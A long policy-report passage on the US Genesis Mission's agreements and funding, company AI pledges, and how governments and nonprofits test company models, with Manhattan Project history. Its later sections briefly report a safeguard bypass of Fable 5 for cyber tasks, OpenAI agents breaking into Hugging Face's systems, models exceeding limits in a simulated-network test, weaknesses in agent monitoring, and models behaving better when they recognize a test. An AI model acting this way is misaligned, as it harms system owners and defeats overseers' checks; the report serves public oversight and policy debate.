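The order requires the platform to meet "security requirements consistent with its national security and competitiveness mission", including the rules on classified information. Helping American companies stay ahead goes beyond the purpose of classification, which is to protect national security.

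The department must also set up "the highest standards of vetting and authorization of users and collaborators" and "uniform and stringent data access and management processes" for outsiders. Under the order, the department decides what those standards are.

The order also requires the department to write "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization", including for inventions from AI-directed experiments. It does not specify whether a university, a company or the government should own such inventions.

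The order barely mentions publication. Every year the secretary must report the mission's results to the president, including "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". It sets no rule for or against publishing, so President Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research remains the general policy. The first report was due on November 24, 2026, and the order does not require anyone to make it public.

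### How the platform works

The department demonstrated the platform at a summit in Washington on July 22, 2026. After several delays, it showed a recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The platform was evidently still under construction, but the video showed how researchers should be able to use it.

They start with a single sign-on, which lets people reach all the mission's resources through one account once their university, laboratory or company has vouched for them. Gina Tourassi, who directs computing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said this had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one, presumably because each laboratory had its own rules for admitting outsiders.

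The Model Access Gateway lets researchers use frontier AI models. They choose a model and receive a key, a code that lets their software use it, with "no waiting on procurement". Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, said the platform "levels the playing field". The gateway could matter most to small universities, which cannot easily pay for heavy use of the best models.

The platform also offers the laboratories' datasets, AI agents that run simulations, and time on supercomputers. A chemist could ask a model to suggest new compounds, have an agent simulate them on a laboratory's computer, and then compare the results with old measurements. Researchers can also connect tools they have built.

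Under the standard data agreement, they must still follow each laboratory's rules and stay within its computing allocations, and only approved people on approved devices can connect from outside. Many teams are just starting. According to the Department of Energy, more than 450 people attended a hackathon where they began adapting their research to the platform.

### AI models at the weapons laboratories

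AI companies were working with the nuclear weapons laboratories before the Genesis Mission began. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories to share. OpenAI installed its models later that year, and Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network, where researchers can use the models for classified research.

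An installed copy of a model keeps data on the laboratory's own machines. A model reached through the gateway may run on a company's computers, which is riskier. The standard data agreement therefore allows outside services only if the partners have approved them in advance and the provider cannot keep the data or train on it.

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists three challenges for the NNSA. In one, the NNSA and the Defense Department will use AI agents to "compress the design, testing, and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components". The others are to speed up the approval of new materials for nuclear weapons and to trace nuclear material, or the debris of an explosion, to its source. The Department of Energy had already asked outsiders for ideas on AI for national security, in a request open until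 January 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*.

Much of this work will presumably be classified. An ordinary Genesis award gives no access to classified information, so a professor would need a separate agreement with one of the weapons laboratories to do the classified work. Universities can therefore join the mission without doing secret work, though the program also helps design nuclear weapons.

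### How a university team gets in

The Department of Energy opened its main competition on March 17, 2026, with $293.76 million to award. *The Genesis Mission* (2026), its call for applications, offered small teams $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and large teams bigger awards for three years.

A university cannot apply alone. A small team needs partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories, companies, and universities or other nonprofit bodies. A large team must include both a laboratory and a company, while a university is "strongly encouraged but not required".

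The company must contribute ideas to the project but need not receive federal money. If it does receive federal money, it must pay at least 20% of its own research costs and at least half the cost of demonstrating or commercializing a product. Universities generally do not have to share costs. The professor in charge must have a permanent job at the university but does not have to be a US citizen.

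The Department of Energy received thousands of applications. On July 22 it selected 278 projects involving 342 institutions, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

| Type of institution | Projects it leads | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
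| Nonprofit organizations | 4 | 13 |
| Other | None | 14 |

Universities lead 60% of the projects. Companies outnumber universities among the participants but lead only 7%. The largest project, worth $60 million over three years, aims to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run. It has 32 partners, including four national laboratories and more than 20 companies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

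Selection did not guarantee money. The department still had to negotiate with each team and could withdraw "for any reason" before signing.

In October the Department of Energy added 12 large projects, worth $159 million, and six small ones. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a total of 297 projects, although the earlier 278 and the new 18 add up to 296. By then the department had begun to write "Super Intelligence" where it had written "AI" in July. The projects are more practical than the new term suggests. The University of California San Diego is expanding a database of RNA structures, and the University of Illinois is looking for better ways to extract rare-earth elements.

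The sums are harder to reconcile than the number of projects. FedScoop reported in July that the department had already allocated $250 million of the $293 million. October's $159 million brings the total to $409 million, so the department must have found more money, counted later years' budgets or included some awards twice. The large awards also grew. Under the March call, they were to be three to five times the size of a small one, or at most $3.75 million, but the 12 in October averaged $13.25 million. The department amended the call in between, and its public listing, *The Genesis Mission*, now gives a maximum of $16 million.

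Small teams can compete for large awards, but applications are due on December 17, 2026, before any of the July teams reaches its six-month review. Reviewers will therefore have to judge many of these teams largely on their plans.

### What the team has to sign

The money comes through an "other transaction", a flexible agreement that is legally neither a grant nor a procurement contract. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) set out the standard terms on July 2. The department posted a revised set on July 20, so the final terms may differ in places.

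One version of the agreement reimburses the team's costs, much as the wartime contracts did. The other pays a fixed amount for each milestone, such as a cleaned-up dataset or a working AI model, but only after the department has accepted it, so the university has to cover its costs until then. Either side can also end the milestone version on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

The partners must also sign a project agreement with one another. If a national laboratory takes part, the agreement usually includes a "bridge agreement", under which the laboratory and the university work together without paying each other. A separate data agreement covers anything confidential.

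Each partner normally owns the data, software and models it produces alone, and the partners share what they make together. If they adapt an existing AI model, they can choose among three arrangements. The team adapting it can own the new model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), all the partners can own them jointly, or the laboratory can own the training code while its partner owns the weights. When the team owns the weights, the original model's license still applies, so a company that supplied the original model keeps some control over what the team can do with the new one.

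The terms on publication depend on whether a project is "open" or "proprietary". In an open project, the partners intend to release their data and model under an open-source license. They show each other papers before publication and have 30 days to object in writing. The team that wants to publish must consider any objections but can publish anyway. Even Stanford, which has strict rules against secret research, could probably accept these terms. Press releases, however, need the department's approval.

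In a proprietary project, a partner can mark datasets and models as confidential for up to five years. This gives companies a reason to contribute, but a doctoral student who relied on a company's protected data could have trouble publishing their thesis. A university that accepts such limits might also lose the export control exemption for fundamental research.

The rules on foreign ties target institutions more than individuals. Foreign organizations need a waiver to take part, although the March call had let applicants propose foreign partners that offered something no American organization could. Project leaders must disclose their foreign jobs, funding and connections. If the department sees a risk, it can require someone to leave the project, and the team cannot appeal.

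For two years after a proprietary project ends, teams also need permission to share unpublished data with foreign-owned bodies, but they may release the same data publicly under an open-source license. The two rules are consistent if the main aim is to stop a foreign competitor from getting an exclusive advantage.

**Secrecy.** The agreement is for "unclassified, publicly releasable research", but the department can review the results at any time to decide whether to classify them. A team that thinks it has produced something secret must send it to the department by registered mail and restrict access to it for up to 30 days after it arrives, or 90 days for information on nuclear energy or materials. If the department does not reply in time, the team's duty under the agreement ends, but the information is not necessarily safe to publish, since it could still be Restricted Data. The sample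 text still cites a 1995 executive order on classification that President Obama replaced in 2009.

Before releasing a model that could help someone design a pathogen or attack a power grid, the partners must test it for dangerous uses. They do this testing themselves, so it is not oversight. The department has more direct control over the project as a whole, because it can inspect the site, audit the records and withhold payment.

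The university also promises, as far as the law allows, to protect the government against claims arising from the project, except where the government is at fault. During the war, by contrast, the government promised to protect the University of Chicago against such claims.

### What the company pledges are worth

In October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits for the Genesis Mission. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that $1 billion would come from Nvidia, $500 million from fellow chipmaker AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The other eight companies, which include Anthropic and Google, account for the remaining $700 million.

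The pledges are about eight times the size of the $293 million call, but the two sums are not directly comparable. A university can spend computing credits only on computing, while it can use a federal award to pay a student or buy a microscope.

The value of a credit also depends on how one counts it. A company might give away computer time that normally sells for $10 million but costs $4 million to provide. Both figures are defensible, and the credits could be worth less than either if researchers use only half of them. Wilkinson reports no common method for valuing the pledges. In July, when the total was just over $800 million, the Department of Energy (2026) called them "reported commitments", which suggests that the companies supplied their own figures. If so, they had an incentive to use the higher price.

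The pledges still have value. Many academic researchers are short of computing power, and free access to a leading model could let a small team attempt work it otherwise couldn't. The companies gain too, because scientists who build their methods around one company's chips or models may become paying customers.

### Who runs the consortium

The pledges go to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the Department of Energy set up in February 2026 to bring companies, universities and laboratories together. TechWerx administers the consortium. According to the department, TechWerx is a "partnership intermediary", an outside body that helps the department work with companies, and is operated by the research institute RTI International. The consortium has working groups on subjects such as robotics and cloud computing. It also promotes funding calls, helps members find partners and handles agreements.

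The Department of Energy chooses the mission's research projects, and a team can win an award without joining the consortium, which does not control the mission. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission, and separate teams under him handle infrastructure, AI models, the national challenges and partnerships with companies, according to the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

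The University of Chicago has a role in the Genesis Mission mainly because it helps run two national laboratories. It owns the company that manages Argonne. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced that Nvidia and Oracle would build two large AI supercomputers there, Solstice and Equinox. The university is also a member of the company that runs Fermilab, which leads a Genesis project to design microchips for extreme cold and radiation.

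The department applied the mission's rules to the laboratories by adding a clause to their management contracts. The clause in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) has much the same terms on data and foreign ties as the university agreements. It applies to "all National Laboratory Awardees", so Argonne's contract presumably has it too. As a manager, the university must ensure that the laboratory follows these rules, but the department still authorizes the work and can end it.

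The Fermilab clause, the call for applications and the sample agreements are public, so a university's faculty could debate the standard terms before the university signed. Nobody outside the project could have done that in Chicago in 1942. The samples do not show which options a particular team chose, such as who owns its model or how long its data will stay confidential. The team gives the department a copy of its project agreement but may black out sensitive business terms. Anyone else may have to make a public records request to see the agreement.

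### Is it a new Manhattan Project?

Trump's order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The White House release *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), issued the same day as the order, mentioned only Apollo as the inspiration.

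The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or very roughly $34 billion in 2022 dollars. In July 2026, the White House put federal commitments to the Genesis Mission at more than $5 billion across more than 15 agencies. FedScoop reported that the Defense Department alone expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. Even with all the company pledges added at face value, the total would be less than a quarter of the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost. The gap could narrow, since the mission is only a year old, but agencies might have spent some of the $5 billion on similar research anyway.

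The whole Manhattan Project was secret, down to the name of the Chicago laboratory. The Genesis Mission publishes a newsletter and is secret only in certain areas, chiefly the NNSA's weapons research and the companies' own models.

Ownership has changed even more. The wartime government owned the bomb and took patent rights back from its atomic contractors. Under the Genesis Mission, the government would own neither the most important tools nor most of the discoveries. Teams can usually keep their inventions, although the department can take a patent if its owner breaks the rules on manufacturing in the United States. AI companies keep their models and can sell them to anyone the law allows.

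The two efforts are also led differently. General Groves had one goal and could cut any research that did not serve it, as he did in Chicago in 1945. Kratsios and Gil have a long list of goals, from childhood cancer to the power grid, and most of the teams proposed their own projects. They can stop a project's federal funding but have no comparable power over the companies whose models and chips the projects use.

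In this respect the mission is more like the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which worked through many separate contracts. But that agency could pay for nearly everything its researchers needed, and the Genesis Mission relies on companies to donate much of the computing.

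## Who gets to study and test company AI models

During the Second World War, the government paid for the most advanced nuclear research and decided who could see it, while universities held many of the contracts. Today, companies own the most advanced AI systems, and a professor or official who wants to examine one closely usually needs the company's consent.

Anyone can pay to use a released model and publish the results. But the public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it may understate what the model could do without its safeguards. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it normally would. To detect this, evaluators may need to study how the company trained the model and what it has done in everyday use.

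Companies give a few government agencies and nonprofit groups deeper access to their AI models. Most universities get access closer to what a paying customer gets, at a discount.

### What universities get

In March 2025 OpenAI set up a consortium called NextGenAI with 15 institutions, most of them universities, including the University of Michigan, MIT and Texas A&M. According to OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), the company committed $50 million in research grants, computing funds and access to its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. An even split would give each institution about $3.3 million. That is less than 0.5% of Michigan's annual research spending, but it could matter a good deal to a single computer science laboratory.

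The announcement contains no terms on who may publish, who owns the results or which tests researchers may run. OpenAI may have settled these points with each university separately. MIT rarely accepts restrictive clauses, so it would presumably have refused to give a company a veto over its papers. Outsiders cannot check this from the announcement, but anyone can read the sample agreements for the Genesis Mission.

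Nearly all the projects that OpenAI described use AI as a tool. Oxford's Bodleian Library is transcribing rare texts, for example, and Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital want to shorten the time needed to diagnose rare diseases. The Harvard project comes closest to studying how the models themselves behave, because it also aims to better align AI's medical decisions with human values. OpenAI does not describe any of the projects as a test of whether its models are dangerous.

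The few examples OpenAI chose for a press release are weak evidence of how company money affects academic research, since OpenAI had reason to pick positive ones and its partners may also be doing more critical work. Still, it is reasonable to worry that company money discourages criticism. Military grants led some Michigan professors to adapt their research to the sponsor's interests, and a professor who depends on a company's credits has a similar reason to avoid a study that might embarrass it. Anthropic considers economic and operational independence a requirement for anyone who evaluates advanced models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A laboratory that relied largely on Anthropic's credits would have trouble meeting that standard when it tested Anthropic's models.

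Limited access has a more direct effect, because it leaves academics unable to answer some questions however much money they have. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is part of an index in which the research center scores AI companies on openness. The report gave OpenAI credit for naming the program that collects web pages and explaining how website owners can opt out, but none for its main public sources of training data, which it had not disclosed. A researcher who tests an OpenAI model therefore cannot rule out that the questions were in its training data. A high score might reflect memory more than ability, and only the company has the records needed to check.

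### Testing by the government

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Companies often give testers a version with reduced or no safeguards, which few academics ever get, so that they can also find out what the model can do when its safeguards don't block it.

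The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. For CAISI to learn whether a model can give accurate advice about a weapon, someone has to compare the model's answers with the correct ones, which may be secret. Officials from several agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security.

The terms that Edwards describes do not require CAISI to publish its results or allow it to delay a release. The companies take part by agreement, and CAISI is also their main point of contact in the government. That role probably helps it get cooperation, but it also gives CAISI a reason to avoid quarrels with the companies it tests.

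On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the intelligence agencies a role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order directed officials to develop, by August 1, a classified way of measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary framework under which companies would show the government their most capable models early.

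*President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives the details. The government could have a model for up to 30 days before the company gave it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of important infrastructure. Those partners would get the model before the general public, so the government's access could begin well over a month before a public launch. Officials would have to protect the company's secrets under confidentiality and nondisclosure rules they had yet to write. The order expressly creates no license or other permit for releasing a model.

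The framework applies only to "covered frontier models", and the threshold for that label is classified. A company may therefore have to ask the government whether its own model is covered.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. If the agency sets a bad threshold, nobody outside it has the access needed to notice. The objection is strong, but the government would still need some secrecy, because a detailed public test of hacking ability could help attackers and leak into later models' training data.

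### How the Commerce Department took two models offline

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was a general-use model built on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and a restricted set of users.

The department acted after reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says that on June 12 the department's export control office ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut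 both models down for everyone that evening.

Under the order, the rule that can require a license for a conversation in a campus laboratory also covered an online service with users worldwide. A university team in the middle of an experiment on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model too, even if every member was American.

On June 26 the government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026)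 reports that neither side explained what technical changes, if any, Anthropic had made.

Anthropic disputed the need for the shutdown, saying that other available models could already do what Amazon had demonstrated and that people defending computer networks routinely did such work. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If they were right, the order achieved little because, as the 1982 panel on scientific secrecy reasoned, a restriction does not help much when the same thing is available elsewhere. But the government never published the specific threat it had in mind, so outsiders had a detailed account from only one side. A senior official told Politico anonymously that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate before it turned to export controls.

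The use of an export control is harder to defend. The Atlantic Council points out that export controls on software normally target particular uses, such as developing a weapon, while this order suspended an entire service for a whole class of people. The Commerce Department also had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, under which it could have investigated Amazon's finding while the models stayed online. That would have been slower, which may be why officials did not want to rely on it.

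At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that companies went along because resisting would have been worse for them than complying. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That seems fair because, although the order is formally voluntary, any company deciding whether to cooperate now knows that the government can take its main product offline in an evening.

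### METR, Apollo and other nonprofit evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could cause serious harm. In its early work for companies, METR had some non-public access and computing credits from them but no formal arrangements or commitments on access, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*.

The terms were still restrictive in 2025. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that evaluators could publish what they found by testing a released model on their own. Results from testing before release, however, were under a nondisclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also had the final say over how its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, described the evaluators' work.

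In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and pressure for outside scrutiny grew. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the incident at OpenAI. They had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

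METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, also each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that in three weeks they found several weaknesses OpenAI had missed. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes. This is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find problems a company's own staff miss. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators published only a broad summary.

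On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised to have an outside auditor or evaluator check their safety controls. The accord sets no common testing method, and the government does not appoint the auditors, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Evaluators at lower tiers get less. On November 16, OpenAI announced a program of "embedded assessors" with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal between companies and even within one company.

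| Evaluator | What it sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models | Its own findings, without approval; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say whether it thinks they were justified |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
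| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data, records of flagged behavior and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
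| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings, except results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November | The internal workings of models, including during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR has a narrower role at OpenAI than at Anthropic. In the first phase, it will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI acknowledged that this covered less than the broad survey METR had proposed.

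Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and critics said the arrangement fell short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors had access to the company's internal Slack messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees at all, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired in a dispute over sharing information, said auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

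The rules on interviews may matter more than the rules on redaction. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts them, they must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They also cannot publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having rumors reported as fact. But an engineer with a serious worry might not want the company to know about the conversation, and METR had asked in October for private interviews. As a safeguard, Apollo can publicly report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

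Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes, so one that was too harsh might not be invited back. METR's reputation gives it some protection, because a company that dropped it would look bad, but a smaller group would have less protection.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. This overstates METR's power, because the examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its behavior, and METR cannot order a company to do anything. METR can, however, publish its findings, while bank examiners generally keep theirs confidential. In this report's terms, METR's access provides disclosure but only weak oversight, since a company could read a damning assessment and release the model anyway. Under the White House accord, a committee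 of the company's own board is supposed to ensure that problems get fixed.

### Where universities fit into government testing

American universities have no formal role in CAISI's testing as Edwards describes it. The specialists on the TRAINS Taskforce come from government agencies. Individual academics contribute to the methods, but this does not give them access to CAISI's tests of unreleased models. For example, a Stanford researcher helped write a standard for reporting tests on chemical and biological risks.

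The Federation of American Scientists would give some universities a larger role. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers as outside assessors of the NSA's standards, and its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their operating agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI companies. The agencies would still make the final decision.

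Lincoln would have no reason to please OpenAI, but it would be checking its own sponsor's work, because it depends on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The department could also keep the assessment secret, so professors on the main MIT campus might learn no more than they do now. Even so, having a second competent group examine a secret threshold would be better than having none.

Britain has involved academics in the work of its testing body, the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor, has been one of its research directors. In 2024 the government announced £8.5 million in grants for outside researchers to study how to protect society from AI's risks. The institute and university researchers have also jointly published experiments on how well AI models change people's political opinions.

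The institute also tests company models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI later disclosed that in August 2026 the institute had told it about a routine test in simulated computer networks, in which models from OpenAI and another company had in some cases gone beyond the limits of the exercise. A grant would not automatically have given a British professor access to those models or the full results. Britain differs from the United States in that academics help run the institute and do some of its research, so people who know what confidential testing involves can also publish in the ordinary way.

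Like CAISI, the British institute depends on American companies voluntarily giving it access. Conner writes that the Trump administration's framework leaves questions unanswered, including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's arrangement could lose much of its value.

### The case for confidential testing

Some tests have to be secret because publishing the questions and the model's best answers would spread dangerous information. A company also cannot properly check whether its model gives correct advice about a nuclear or biological weapon if its staff lack the classified information or the expertise to recognize a correct answer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, considers outside testing particularly useful in such areas.

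Companies also have commercial secrets, which can be hard to separate from safety information. Details of how a company trained a model could help a competitor copy it but also help an evaluator explain why it misbehaves. Anthropic handles this by showing evaluators far more than it shows the public and letting them publish their reasoning. Without some promise of confidentiality, companies would probably show outsiders much less.

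The reply is that when a company or an agency announces that a model passed a test, other scientists need to know what the test was before they can decide whether passing it means anything. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard that the Stanford researcher helped write, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask companies to report what they tested, how they tested it and how the results affected their decisions. Companies can report most of this without publishing dangerous answers. De Mooy similarly argues that, under the government's framework, officials could publish the level of ability that triggers a review and keep the test itself classified, much as export rules have long given public limits for encryption and computer hardware.

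In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, with enough access to judge what the company had removed from the public version. It found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. The public still could not see the missing passages, but no longer had to rely only on Anthropic's word that it had good reason to remove them.

The second review was less reassuring. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that its Opus 4.6 model could automate research and development. Most of its tests had become too easy for the model, so the conclusion rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. An outside academic could not have repeated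 the survey, because it asked whether the model could do the work of junior researchers at Anthropic, which only employees could judge.

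## What the public is told, and how long it takes

Outsiders learn about restricted research from official announcements, declassified files, records requests, audits, congressional inquiries and people inside the projects. Some of these sources take decades to produce anything, and none is complete.

### Six ways to find out

Official release is usually the fastest way for the public to get information. The Department of Energy, for example, publishes yearly report cards on its laboratories and sample agreements for the Genesis Mission. But the institution that publishes the information also decides what to leave out. The University of Michigan did not disclose in its early announcements that Los Alamos had committed no money to the planned computing center.

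Under the order President Obama signed in 2009, most classified records of lasting historical value are declassified after 25 years, though agencies can exempt some. Restricted Data has no such time limit. A declassified report may still sit in an archive until someone asks for it.

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request records from a federal agency. The requester must describe the records well enough for officials to find them, which is hard when the public doesn't know the project exists. The act's nine exemptions include classified information, trade secrets and internal deliberations.

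Auditors and inspectors general can see much that the public cannot, including classified programs. They look mainly for waste, fraud and broken rules, and they have no authority to decide whether a weapon is worth developing. Their public reports leave out secret material, so readers may learn that a program went wrong without learning how.

Congress can demand documents, hold hearings and withhold funding. But members who receive classified briefings cannot repeat what they hear. Congress also does not have to release its own papers under FOIA, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* explains.

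Insiders sometimes reveal what no outsider would have thought to ask about. Federal law protects employees who take classified concerns to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees, but not those who take them to a newspaper. Using official channels can also have no effect, as when Chicago scientists petitioned Truman in 1945.

### The Smyth Report, six days after Hiroshima

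In early 1944, Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who also worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory, suggested a public report on the bomb project. General Groves commissioned it that spring. Smyth wrote it in a Princeton office with bars on the windows and an armed guard next door. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, and two assistants edited and censored the drafts. Truman approved the report's release on August 9, 1945, and the public could read it on August 12, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima.

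The report was prompt only by comparison with the bombing. Fermi's reactor had started up under the Chicago stadium 32 months earlier.

Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* named the main sites and leaders and explained the physics of fission in some detail. It disclosed that the first reactor contained about six tons of uranium metal, arranged in a regular lattice within blocks of graphite, and that an experiment in July 1942 had given a "multiplication factor" of 1.007. This factor is the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the one before, and a chain reaction can sustain itself only if it is at least 1. The July result therefore showed that a large enough reactor should work.

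Smyth and Tolman had agreed on rules for what to include. The information had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to pass at least one of two secrecy tests:

- Competent scientists already knew it or could work it out.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a team of no more than 15 people in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year.

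These rules kept out the design of the bomb, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. Groves wanted the last two left out because ordinary scientists could hardly do that work without materials they had no way to get. They were therefore unlikely to discover the results on their own.

Publishing so much served security as well as public debate. Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens could decide national policy wisely only if they were informed. Groves wanted a clear limit on what people could say, since thousands who had worked on the project were about to start talking about it. Anything in the report was safe to discuss, and he warned in the foreword that people who disclosed more could face severe penalties under the Espionage Act. He also wanted the report to credit those who deserved it, because he thought they would then be less likely to break security. James Chadwick,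 who led the British scientists on the project, was alarmed when he first read the report but came to accept that releasing some facts might help protect the essential ones.

The rules also distorted the story. Smyth acknowledged that the space he gave each group had little to do with its importance. He covered the Metallurgical Laboratory most fully, partly because so much of its work was safe to describe. Readers could easily conclude that physicists had built the bomb almost by themselves, because the censors had removed much of the material on the chemists, metallurgists and weapon designers.

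### The plutonium injections, fifty years later

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, three of them at the University of Chicago. According to the Nuclear Museum, the doctors wanted to learn to estimate how much plutonium remained in a person's body from how much they excreted. This would help protect people who worked with plutonium. None of the doctors expected the injections to help the patients.

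President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) in 1994 to investigate these and other experiments, and it reported in 1995. In *Chapter 5* of its report, the committee concluded that most of the patients probably did not know they were in an experiment that could not benefit them, and so could not have consented to it. The records were incomplete, but all but one of the members considered this the most plausible reading of them.

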